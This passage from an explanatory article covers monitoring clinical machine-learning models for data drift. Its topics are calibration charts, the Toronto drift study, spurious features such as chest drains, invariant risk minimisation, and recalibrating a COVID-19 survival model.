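S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W)

Suppose a child has a predicted probability of 0.2 and δ is 2. The odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, so g(p) is one third. W is log(0.333/0.2), or +0.51, if the child needs a bed, and log(0.667/0.8), or −0.18, if the child goes home. If 20% of such children need a bed, the average step is −0.04 and the chart stays low. If a third of them need one, the average step is +0.05 and the chart climbs.

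Franck and colleagues recalculate the chart's limit at every time point to suit the current mix of patients, because predictions near 0.5 produce different steps from predictions near 0 or 1. They simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes assuming the predicted probabilities are exactly right, update the chart for each set, and choose the limit so that only a small share of the simulated values, such as 0.5%, exceeds it. The next round of simulations starts from the values below the limit.

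With that share at 0.5%, a false alarm should occur about once in 200 time points. In simulations with well-calibrated predictions, the average wait for a false alarm was between 205 and 234 time points. When the true odds were double the predicted odds, the chart took an average of 37 time points to raise an alarm with one case per time point, and 20 with three. Individual waits varied widely. With one case per time point, a tenth of the false alarms came within about 40 time points, so a single early alarm is weak evidence of miscalibration.

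The method uses only predictions and outcomes, so it also works for a model whose supplier keeps its design secret. But the model has to be calibrated at the start. Franck and colleagues tried the chart on a neural network that distinguished vehicles from animals and whose scores were much too extreme. When they fitted the formula to 10,000 images, a score of 0.99 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.66. The chart rose rapidly on the raw scores. After they recalibrated the scores on 2,500 of the images, the chart stayed within its limits for the other 7,500.

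### A harmless alarm and a missed failure

The hospital example shows how a test on inputs can raise an alarm when the model's accuracy has not changed. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a quarter and still uses its model from quarter 1, which ignores the door. A new car park opens on the east side, and the share of patients who use the east door rises from 50% to 56%, equally among those who need a bed and those who do not. A two-sample test on the door gives a p-value of about 0.007 and raises an alarm, but the model is still right 75% of the time. With 100 patients a quarter, the same rise would give a p-value of about 0.4.

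Now suppose the hospital uses the model that relies on the door, and the building work ends. In quarter 4, 90% of the patients who needed a bed and 10% of the others came in through the east door, or half of all patients. In quarter 5, half of each group comes in through it, so the total is still half of all patients. The share of patients with sign S also stays the same.

| Change | Patients using the east door | Model's error rate | Test on each input | Error-rate detector |
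|---|---|---|---|---|
| New car park, model ignores the door | 50% to 56% | 25% to 25% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Building work ends, model follows the door | 50% to 50% | 10% to 50% | No alarm | Alarm |

Testing the inputs together would work better. S and T agreed for 70% of patients in quarter 4 but only 50% in quarter 5, so the model now gives fewer highly confident answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on its predicted probabilities could detect this change with about 370 patients a quarter. But if the door (T) were the model's only input, the inputs and predictions would have the same distribution in both quarters, and no test without outcomes could detect the failure, however many patients the hospital saw.

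Outcomes help detect harmful drift only if the owner chooses a suitable chart. In quarter 5, the average prediction and the share of patients who need a bed are both still 50%, so a calibration chart designed to detect doubled odds would keep falling by about 0.03 per patient. A chart designed to detect overconfident predictions (γ = 1/2) would rise by about 0.26 per patient.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

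Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested ways to monitor a model without using patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 adults admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model, an LSTM network, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

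For each experiment, the team trained the model on one group of patients, such as those at academic hospitals. The detector then used MMD to compare the model's predictions for that group with its predictions for another. The team had chosen to use MMD on predictions because it did best on artificial changes, in which they added noise to the records or swapped inputs. They repeated each test with increasing numbers of patients.

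The table lists the main changes they tested. BNP is a blood marker of heart failure, D-dimer of blood clots, and troponin of heart damage. The last column gives the largest fall in AUROC that the article reports for a group of patients.

| Change | Alarm | Largest reported fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| From academic to community hospitals | No | – |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes | 0.05 (aged 65 or older) |
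| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | – |
| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | 0.26 (nervous system diseases) |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes | 0.16 (digestive diseases) |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No | – |

The detector also reacted to patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals, and to age groups under 65, but not to patients' sex. It raised no alarm for the pandemic as a whole because pooling the months hid a change in April 2020, during the first wave. A daily test on the latest 14 days of patients did detect that change.

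The laboratory results show why an owner cannot predict which changes will matter. The detector found nothing after a new troponin test was introduced, although that sounds like a serious change. But when one hospital ordered fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, the model lost accuracy for several groups of patients. The model had probably also learned from which tests doctors order, as models did in the Boston intensive care data, and ordering habits had changed. The study did not test this explanation.

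Subasri and colleagues call these changes harmful because the drift alarms came with a lower AUROC, a lower AUPRC or both. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, reflects the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct across different cutoffs, and it also falls when the outcome becomes rarer. The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions. For younger patients, moving from community to academic hospitals raised AUROC by 0.07 and lowered AUPRC by 0.26. The largest falls are the most extreme results from many diagnosis groups, some of them small, so chance probably explains part of their size.

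The team then simulated live use from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared several ways of updating the model. Updating after an alarm worked better than never updating or updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings used a p-value threshold of 0.01, tests on 1,000 hospital stays, an update interval of 120 days and data from the previous 60 days, which allowed for late outcomes. Training for longer at each update made the model overfit the new data and forget the old. Training only on patients the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged, worked less well than training on all patients.

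The size of the benefit is doubtful. The article reports that during the pandemic, AUROC was 0.44 higher with alarm-triggered updates than with no updates. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56. If the updated model scored 0.85, the other would have scored 0.41, which is worse than chance. Such a low score is implausible for a model that scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups the article reports, so the 0.44 may be a misprint. The team also tried many settings, and if they chose the best ones using the same 18 months of data, the comparison is biased in favour of alarm-triggered updates. The study is better evidence that alarms can help to time updates than of how much accuracy those updates preserve.

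The researchers also tried changing the training data to address the difference between hospital types. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both types. A model trained only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more community data to a model steadily worsened its performance at academic hospitals, so extra data from another site can do harm even when its outcomes are accurate.

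### How a spurious correlation hides drift

An error-rate detector can detect a change only if the change causes the model to make more errors. Suppose that in quarter 4, while the model relies on the door, staff begin to record sign S less carefully, and its match rate falls permanently from 75% to 60%. The model is still right 90% of the time because T still works, so the detector raises no alarm. When the building work ends, the hospital discovers that the door no longer predicts illness and that S, the model's fallback, is much less useful than before.

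Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, describe this problem in general terms. They distinguish the distribution of all cases from the distribution of the cases that the model receives while some hidden circumstance C, such as the building work, has a fixed value:

p*(x,y) = Σ_c p*(x,y,c), compared with p*(x,y | C = c)

A large change in the first may produce only a small change in the second, so a detector that monitors the data can miss the change. A detector that monitors the model can miss it too, because the model relies on the spurious input and its errors stay constant.

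While the model still works, current decisions don't require an alarm. The delay in detection matters later, when the correlation ends and the hospital has to deal with two changes at once. A calibration chart might have given some warning, because the model's probabilities still depend partly on S. After S deteriorates, the model is right 93% of the time instead of 96% when S and T agree, and 86% instead of 75% when they disagree.

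### Asking a person about the explanation

Lalletti and Teso's remedy, ebc-exstream, monitors which inputs the model relies on. It builds on an earlier detector called exstream, and uses SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. The procedure has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, calculate the contributions for an incoming case.
2. Measure how much they differ from past ones, and feed the difference into an ordinary detector such as DDM, ADWIN or Page–Hinkley.
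3. Scale the sizes of the contributions so that they add up to 1, and calculate their entropy, −Σ w_i log w_i, where w_i is the share of input i.
4. If the entropy is below a threshold, show the latest explanation to a person who knows the subject, and ask which inputs are spurious.
5. Add copies of the training records in which those inputs have random values, and update the model.

Entropy is low when a few inputs dominate and high when many contribute equally. Lalletti and Teso treat low entropy as a sign of a spurious correlation, so the system triggers a request for help only when the model seems to rely on only a few inputs.

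The last step would work well in the hospital example. If a nurse marked the door as spurious and the hospital added one randomised copy of every record from quarter 4, T's match rate in the training data would fall from 90% to 70%. Since S matches 75% of the time, the updated model would follow S again.

The entropy rule would be less helpful there. The model from quarter 1 uses only S, so its entropy is 0, and the rule would trigger a question about a good clinical sign. In the model that follows the door, S has a weight of 1.10 and T a weight of 2.20, which gives them shares of one third and two thirds. The entropy is 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two inputs, so the rule would probably not trigger a question. Low entropy may be a better clue when there are many inputs, but a single strong predictor can still be genuine, and a spurious one can still be among many.

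Lalletti and Teso tested the method with three simple models on two datasets with added spurious correlations. In the first, the models classified 40,000 simple shapes by size, colour and form, and the correct rule changed three times, once every 10,000 examples. They created the spurious correlation by setting the label to "yes" whenever a shape was green or square, which encouraged the models to ignore size. The second dataset contained 45,312 half-hourly records of Australian electricity prices, with an artificial link between high demand and the label.

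On the shapes, exstream detected almost none of the changes with two of the models. With the third, it raised three alarms, one of them false. On the electricity data, it missed changes with some settings. When combined with ADWIN, it raised far too many alarms because the researchers had lowered the threshold to make up for its lack of sensitivity. The new method detected several more changes in time but still missed some. It made between 13 and 106 requests for help on the shapes and at most five on the electricity data.

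Lalletti and Teso describe these experiments as preliminary. Nobody knows exactly when the electricity market changed, so they took the dates from another detector, which may have made mistakes. The added correlations also stayed in place throughout, whereas the building work begins and ends. If a correlation changes, a person's earlier answers may become outdated, and the system would have to ask again.

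### Finding the cause of a drop

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a likely cause. Guan and colleagues describe a study of an emergency department model, trained before COVID-19, whose performance fell during the pandemic. The researchers tracked SHAP contributions over time and found that respiratory inputs had changed in importance, which suggested a plausible medical cause.

Monitoring a model's explanations cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes until the model has learned from new outcomes. A fixed model's explanation of a case depends only on that case's inputs, so the explanations can change only if the inputs do. In quarter 5, for example, the model that follows the door would still give T twice the weight of S for every patient, although T had become useless.

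An owner who has outcome data can divide a loss of accuracy among its causes. The door model's accuracy fell from 90% to 50% between quarters 4 and 5. The inputs changed, with S and T agreeing less often, and so did the probability of needing a bed given the inputs, which is concept drift. If only the inputs had changed, accuracy would have been 0.5 × 96.4% + 0.5 × 75% = 85.7%. By this calculation, the change in inputs accounts for 4.3 of the 40 percentage points lost, and concept drift accounts for the other 35.7.

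The order of the calculation affects how the loss is divided. If only the probability of needing a bed had changed, accuracy would have been 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%, so concept drift would account for 30 points and the inputs for 10. A common compromise, also used in SHAP, is to average over all possible orders, which gives about 33 points for concept drift and 7 for the inputs. This division is reasonable, but the exact split is partly a convention.

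Neither number is enough to identify the building work, which requires knowing how the hospital operates. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that failed when another hospital adopted it. Researchers diagrammed which variables influence which others and traced the failure to different rules for admitting patients to intensive care. Guan and colleagues also describe H-LLM, which uses a large language model to suggest causes for a decline and ways to adapt. In tests on healthcare and financial data, it produced fewer false alarms than older methods. Its suggestions are still hypotheses, which an owner can check against the records.

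Sometimes comparing patient groups is enough to explain an apparent drop in a model's performance. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. They measured how many flagged patients staff would have to assess to find one who was at risk. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021, after the medical center started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patients, the number was still 22, so retraining would have been the wrong response to the jump.

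### Alarms that are false, late or ambiguous

Even after correcting for the number of inputs, repeated testing over time can produce false alarms. The Toronto simulation tested for drift every day for about 550 days. With a threshold of 0.01, it would have produced five or six alarms even if nothing had changed, probably in clusters because successive 14-day windows share most of their patients. CUSUM charts avoid part of this problem because their limits account for repeated testing. Even a real change may be too small to matter. Davis and colleagues argue that owners need thresholds based on what affects care, such as errors near the treatment cutoff. They also argue that a change in the inputs need not lead to an update until it affects accuracy in a way that matters to patients.

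Drift is harder to detect when outcomes arrive late, because tests on inputs and predictions can miss concept drift entirely. An owner can use these tests as an early warning and confirm the result once the outcomes arrive, but the model may make bad decisions in the meantime.

Outcomes can mislead as well, because a model that helps prevent the events it predicts will seem to overestimate risk. Davis and colleagues found a possible case in a Vanderbilt model that predicts readmission. In the last year of monitoring, actual readmissions may have begun to fall relative to predicted ones. The hospital might have become better at keeping patients well after discharge, or the model might have become less accurate. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions cannot distinguish between these explanations, and if care did improve, recalibrating the model would hide the improvement.

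Small groups of patients are difficult to monitor. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.5%. Monitoring the group separately could reveal the change, but the group often has too few patients. With 50 patients a month and a predicted risk of 10%, the expected number of events is five, and any count from one to nine would be unremarkable. Even if the true risk doubled, many months would still fall within that range.

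Adding up evidence over time, as a CUSUM chart does, helps, although the alarm comes later. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could also pool their data. Pooling would work for a change that affects all of them, such as a new treatment guideline, but it could hide a problem at one hospital, such as a changed laboratory code.

Explanations can also change when the data hasn't drifted. Retraining may by chance produce an equally accurate model that relies on different inputs, and a detector like exstream could mistake the change in explanations for drift. A sensible check is to train several models on resampled records from the same period and measure how much their explanations differ. A change after an update deserves attention only if it is larger than those differences.

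## Training models to rely on relations that last

A drift detector can raise an alarm only after something has changed. Another approach is to train a model to rely on relations that are unlikely to change. If a relation has held in many periods or hospitals despite their differences, it will probably hold in the next one.

This reasoning works only if the past periods already differ in the way the future will. At the hospital with two doors, comparing the first four quarters would show that the door is unreliable. But if the hospital had only the records from quarters 3 and 4, during the building work, the door would look as stable as sign S and more accurate.

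Mixing data from different periods discards information about which correlations change over time. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a model that distinguishes cows from camels by the background, because most photographs of cows show green pasture. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow, but shuffling the two collections together removes this evidence.

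### A chest drain as a misleading clue

A pneumothorax is a leak of air into the space around a lung, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. A model trained on hospital images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It will then score well in tests but miss undiagnosed patients.

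Chest drains are common in the images that researchers use. In one set described in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), 156 of the 195 images with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and others in which a model had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports that performance fell on two public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains.

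Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, and a model can use two features. The first is a visible lung edge, which matches the diagnosis 75% of the time. The second is a drain, which appears in 10% of the images without a pneumothorax, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid. Among images with the same diagnosis, the two features are independent. In year 3, a new guideline advises doctors to let most pneumothoraxes heal without a drain.

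| Year | Pneumothorax images with a drain | Accuracy if the model follows the drain | Accuracy if it follows the lung edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 55% | 75% |

A model fitted to the pooled records of years 1 and 2 bases its prediction on the drain whenever the two features point to different answers, so its accuracy falls to 55% in year 3.

### Drawing a diagram of what may change

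In *Counterfactual Normalization*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) contrast reactive methods, which need data from the new setting, with proactive methods, which prepare a model before the change. They use a causal diagram to find the paths that may change, then try to remove the influence of those paths while keeping that of the stable ones.

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, add shift variables to such diagrams. A shift variable stands for something that differs between settings, such as the hospital, the period or a policy. An arrow from it to a feature means that the feature's relation to its other causes can change. The X-ray example has three paths:

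pneumothorax → lung edge → image

pneumothorax → drain → image

treatment policy → drain

The lung edge depends on anatomy, so the hospital can expect that path to last. The drain depends on the treatment policy, so its relation to the diagnosis is spurious in the sense used here, even though the disease does lead to the drain. The hospital can leave the drain out of the model's inputs or, if the model reads whole images, digitally remove it from the training images. Butler and colleagues suggest digital removal for skin cancer models, which can learn to rely on the marks clinicians draw around suspicious areas.

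A diagram is useful because similar changes in the data can require different remedies. Butler and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitoring equipment is different. The hospital needs to recalibrate the measurements, because the same patient produces different readings on its equipment. Giving more weight to training patients who resemble the second hospital's patients would not help.

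The way patients are selected can also create an unstable relation. Suppose a specialist hospital admits only people with severe heart failure or severe asthma. Every patient there without severe asthma has severe heart failure, so asthma appears to protect against heart failure. This relation weakens at a hospital that admits more freely. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each training patient by 1 divided by the probability of admission for that kind of patient, so a patient with a 20% chance of admission counts five times. The weighting requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

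An owner can also keep the unstable feature but correct for its effect. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, do this for chest drains. They built training sets in which 75% of the images with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. If the two diagnoses are equally common, the prevalence of pneumothorax is 75% among images with a drain and 25% among the rest. A model trained on these images learns two different starting points, which the following formula replaces with a single reference prevalence:

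new odds = old odds × (odds at the reference prevalence) / (odds at the prevalence in the image's group)

With a reference prevalence of 50%, the correction divides the odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for images without one. A predicted probability of 60% for a patient with a drain drops to 33%, and a probability of 40% for a patient without a drain rises to 67%, so the second patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group, weighting the cases so that both diagnoses count equally.

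They tested a standard image network on 100 images from the public CheXpert collection, split evenly among the four combinations of drain and diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.995 on images where the drain and the diagnosis agreed. On images where they disagreed, it was 0.23, far worse than chance, because the network usually ranked treated patients without a pneumothorax above untreated patients with one. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. The network had therefore also learned something about the lungs, but the drain had outweighed it. The correction did better than several methods that try to remove the drain from the network's internal representation and one that retrains only the final layer on balanced data.

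The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 also shows how much accuracy the corrected model loses while the drain is still a good clue. A person or another system must recognise the drain every time the model is used. The study did not follow a real change in practice, and its CheXpert drain labels came from another model, which makes mistakes.

Removing or correcting an unstable feature is not always worthwhile. Butler and colleagues discuss a model that predicts severe dementia using prescriptions of donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug. A prescription is a good predictor of severe dementia within two years at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, but a much weaker one at a clinic that prescribes it early. They would normally leave the prescription out, but might keep it if a stress test showed that a change in prescribing policy would reduce performance only slightly. They could also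 reweight the data if they already had records from the new clinic. The X-ray example is easy to stress test. If a share d of pneumothorax images show a drain, predicting pneumothorax from the drain alone has an accuracy of (d + 0.9)/2, which exceeds 75% as long as d is above 60%.

The diagram may also be wrong, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete. For example, a lung edge can be harder to see when a patient is lying down, so the supposedly stable sign could weaken if a larger share of patients are bedridden. Removing the drain from the pictures may leave other traces of treatment, such as dressings, that the model can use.

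### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for stable relations in the data and doesn't require a diagram. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which summarises the inputs, and a classifier w, which turns the summary into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in period e. Arjovsky and colleagues choose Φ and w to minimise

Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to the condition that, for every period e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower loss than w.

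In the X-ray example, suppose Φ keeps only the lung edge. The probability of pneumothorax is 75% when the edge is visible and 25% when it isn't, in both years, so the same classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the drain, the probability of pneumothorax when no drain is present is 10% in year 1 and 25% in year 2. No single classifier is best in both years, so this representation fails the condition. But if drains had appeared in 90% of pneumothorax images in both years, it would have met the condition.

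It is hard to solve this problem exactly, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier for every period. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version that adds a penalty instead:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Now Φ produces the prediction itself, for instance as log odds, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the slope is zero, making the predictions slightly more or less extreme would not reduce the loss in that period.

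For a model that uses only the drain, fitted to both years, the slope is −0.073 in year 1, when more extreme predictions would fit better, and +0.073 in year 2, when less extreme ones would. For a model that uses only the lung edge, the slope is zero in both years. The drain model's total log loss is lower by 0.29, but its penalty is only 0.0107 × λ, so the lung-edge model has the lower objective value only if λ is above about 27. Even a large λ does not guarantee that the model will ignore the drain. The practical version checks only one slope per year, so with two years, some models that combine both features also satisfy the condition.

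In theory, an invariant predictor is guaranteed to work in new periods too, but only if the model is linear and the training environments are sufficiently diverse, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains.

### Minimising the worst loss

A more cautious owner might choose the model f whose worst period is the least bad:

minimise over f: max_e R_e(f)

When trained on years 1 and 2 with this method, the model relies on the drain. Following the drain gives error rates of 10% and 20%, so its worst is 20%, while following the lung edge gives 25% in both years. The method prepares the model for the worst past year, but year 3 is much worse.

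Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, a model that minimises the worst loss across training periods also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising a weighted average of the losses in those periods. Worst-case training therefore works like pooling the data with different weights. In the X-ray example, no weighting of years 1 and 2 makes the lung edge more accurate than the drain.

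Worst-case training works better if the owner divides the data by the suspected feature, in this case into four groups, one for each combination of drain and diagnosis. A model that follows the drain is wrong about every patient with an untreated pneumothorax, so its worst group has an error rate of 100%. A model that follows the lung edge has an error rate of 25% in all four groups, the lowest possible worst case. Ye and colleagues point out that this approach, called Group DRO, requires group labels during training. So someone must first suspect the drain and label it in the training images.

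### Whether these methods beat the latest model

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether any method can prepare a model for the future using only past data. They used six tasks, including news summarisation and the American school portraits, and withheld future data even during tuning. The simplest competitor was the latest model, trained on the newest period starting from the previous model's weights.

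The table gives average accuracy in percent for four of the tasks. The models predicted a person's sex from a portrait, the topic of a headline, the subject of a scientific paper from its title, and the type of land use in a satellite image. The tests covered the next ten years for the portraits, three for the headlines, and six for the papers and satellite images.

| Training method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
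|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Full history pooled | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 90.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 | 30.5 |
| Worst-case training | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |

Neither IRM nor worst-case training beat the latest model on any of these tasks. Worst-case training did not give better results even in the worst future year. On the portraits, it averaged 79.8% accuracy that year, compared with 86.9% for the latest model. Pooling the full history did slightly better on satellite images, but the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

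Madaan and colleagues also tried to forecast the next model by extending the latest change in the model's weights. The forecast model did worse than the latest model on all four tasks. In a separate check on news summaries, they used future data to choose the step size, and the best step was often smaller than the latest change or even in the opposite direction.

These results are strong evidence against using IRM or worst-case training as a general remedy for drift, but weaker evidence about cases like the chest drain. None of the datasets contains a known misleading feature whose relation with the outcome varied in the past and then failed. Language and fashion change gradually, and new terms appear that are absent from past data, which favours a model trained on recent data. The test of IRM also used λ = 1, which would be far too low in the X-ray example, although the right value depends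 on the data. On two of the four tasks, the published figures for IRM, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for an unrelated method, so some may be copying errors. Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data change, which a causal diagram is meant to provide.

The choice of model also affects how quickly accuracy declines, but a slow decline alone is a poor reason to choose a model. Holzinger and Colletti found that convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns, were up to about 93% accurate on portraits from the period they were trained on but lost about 14 percentage points on later ones. A small network with no built-in knowledge of image structure lost only 7.1 points, but it started at 69.3%. On average, the convolutional network was still much more accurate on later portraits, at about 79%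 compared with 62%.

Networks already trained on other images, with only a final layer fitted to the portraits, lost 7.9 to 10.4 points. Their features may be less tied to one period, but their earlier training may also have included images from later decades. On scientific papers, most models lost only about three points. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the language model underlying all of these models had already learned the later vocabulary. The study did not match models for size or test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the results do not show why some types of model decay faster.

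### When to keep retraining on every feature

Removing every unstable relation could leave a hospital's model with very little to use. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that nearly every recorded observation depends on local practice, including who orders a test, when they order it, and which machine runs it. They also point out that radiologists ask why a doctor ordered an image, and they see no reason a model should not use such information too.

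They suggest splitting the model in two. One part turns local records into a description of the patient's condition, and the other makes predictions from that description. Only the first part needs retraining when local practice changes. Grouping codes into clinical concepts, as in the Boston intensive care study, is a simple version of this. Lasko and colleagues describe a more advanced one for retinal scans, in which the first part maps the tissue layers and the second recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. Retraining only the first part on scans from the new scanner lowered the error rate there to 3%. This worked because the researchers knew which layers the first part had to find and could label them.

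Lasko and colleagues accept that retraining the whole model on local data can also be practical and effective. In the X-ray example, relying on the drain gains 5 percentage points under year 2 conditions but loses 20 after the guideline changes, until the hospital replaces the model. The gain outweighs the loss only if the drain stays useful for more than four times as long as the replacement takes. Four months is enough to break even if the hospital can replace the model within a month, but it takes at least four years if confirmed outcomes take a year to arrive.

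Continued retraining on all features is therefore the better policy when outcomes arrive quickly, relations change gradually or rarely, and a temporary loss of accuracy does little harm. It is also the sensible default when nobody knows which relations are likely to fail. These conditions largely held for the weekly influenza model. They do not hold when outcomes arrive slowly or when a planned change, such as a new treatment guideline, is about to break a relation the model depends on. The owner can also run a second model that uses only stable features alongside the main one and switch to it when such a change is due.

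Average accuracy can still be the wrong basis for this choice. Even in year 1, when following the drain is 90% accurate, a model that does so misses every pneumothorax that doctors have not yet drained. A hospital that wants help finding undiagnosed cases should not let its model rely on the drain, even if treatment policy never changes.

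## Controlling each update: a COVID-19 survival model and the rules for medical devices

If an owner keeps retraining a model on every feature, some updates will pick up a correlation that soon fails. The owner can reduce that risk by changing only what is necessary in the model and testing each new version before anyone relies on it. A model for COVID-19 patients in New York shows how much a very small change can achieve.

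### A survival model that monitored itself

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) built models to predict at admission whether a patient with COVID-19 would survive the next 28 days. They used the records of 34,912 adults at 12 hospitals in the New York area. They fitted the first versions on 7,346 patients from March and April 2020, tested them on 1,889 patients from a hospital left out of the fitting, and then ran them in date order on 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022.

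In the first weeks, 23% of patients died within 28 days, compared with 11% of later patients. A model without updates therefore predicted far too many deaths. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.772 at the test hospital and 0.758 in the later patients), but its calibration became much worse. The team measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The ICI is similar to the ECE, but the observed frequency is estimated from a smooth curve instead of bins. It rose from 0.047 to 0.119, so the later predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average.

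The self-monitoring version worked as follows:

1. Take the latest 2,000 patients and calculate the current model's ICI on them.
2. If the ICI is above 0.03, update the model on those 2,000 patients.
3. Wait for the 28-day outcomes before using the update on new patients.
4. Move the window forward by 500 patients and repeat.

At the average rate of admissions, 2,000 patients took about eight weeks to arrive and 500 took about two. When Levy and colleagues skipped the wait, as the lung transplant study had, the results were too optimistic.

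They tried this with three types of model. One was NOCOS, a survival calculator the hospitals already used, and the others were a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees. Each had six inputs, including the patient's age and the same three blood measurements. The table shows how each kind of update performed on the later patients.

| Update | ICI, NOCOS | ICI, logistic regression | ICI, boosted trees | AUROC, range over the three |
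|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.758–0.762 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.753–0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.755–0.759 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.749–0.756 |
| Refit with a new choice of inputs | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.736–0.758 |

Adjusting only the intercept achieved almost all of the improvement. Refitting the models with newly chosen inputs calibrated them no better, and it lowered the boosted trees' AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736. The team also tried a logistic regression that adjusted its coefficients at every step, whether or not the ICI had passed 0.03. Its ICI was 0.024, slightly worse than with the simpler corrections. The team chose to adjust the intercept and slope for NOCOS and the logistic regression, and only the intercept for the trees, because these updates need fewer patients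 and keep the same inputs.

Without updates, all three models had a negative net benefit over a wide range of cutoffs, so doctors who followed them would have made worse decisions than doctors with no model. Updating the models made the net benefit generally positive, and their calibration was then similar across virus variants, sexes and ethnic groups.

These results are probably slightly optimistic, because Levy and colleagues chose the window size and the threshold by trying several values on data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period. They also tested the updating only by replaying past records. Triage and palliative care teams did use the original calculator, however, so it may have influenced some of the recorded outcomes.

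### From one adjusted number to a full refit

Logistic recalibration is the usual name for adjusting the intercept and slope. It leaves the old model as it is and corrects its output:

new log odds = a + b × (old log odds)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power b and then multiplying them by e^a, which is also the formula behind Franck and colleagues' calibration chart. The intercept a moves every prediction up or down. The slope b makes predictions more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1. The owner finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes, with the old log odds as its only input. An intercept-only update keeps b at 1.

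Suppose the old model gives two patients a risk of 20% and 80%, which are odds of 0.25 and 4.

| Correction | Patient at 20% | Patient at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| a = −0.69, b = 1 (halves the odds) | 11% | 67% |
| a = 0, b = 0.5 (takes the square root of the odds) | 33% | 67% |
| a = −0.69, b = 0.5 (both) | 20% | 50% |

Halving the odds is right if the outcome has become rarer for everyone, as death from COVID-19 did, and taking their square root is right if the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Neither correction changes how patients rank by predicted risk, as long as b is positive. AUROC changed slightly in New York because the team pooled predictions from successive versions with different corrections.

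Model revision, as Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) call it in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, is a larger step. The owner fits a small model that takes as inputs the old prediction and a few variables whose effects may have changed. This would solve the short-stay ward problem from the first section, where the risk of admission for a child with mild asthma rose from 10% to 40% while the risk for broken arms stayed the same. The revised model would add a term for mild asthma with a weight of log 6, or 1.79, and leave the other children's predictions unchanged.

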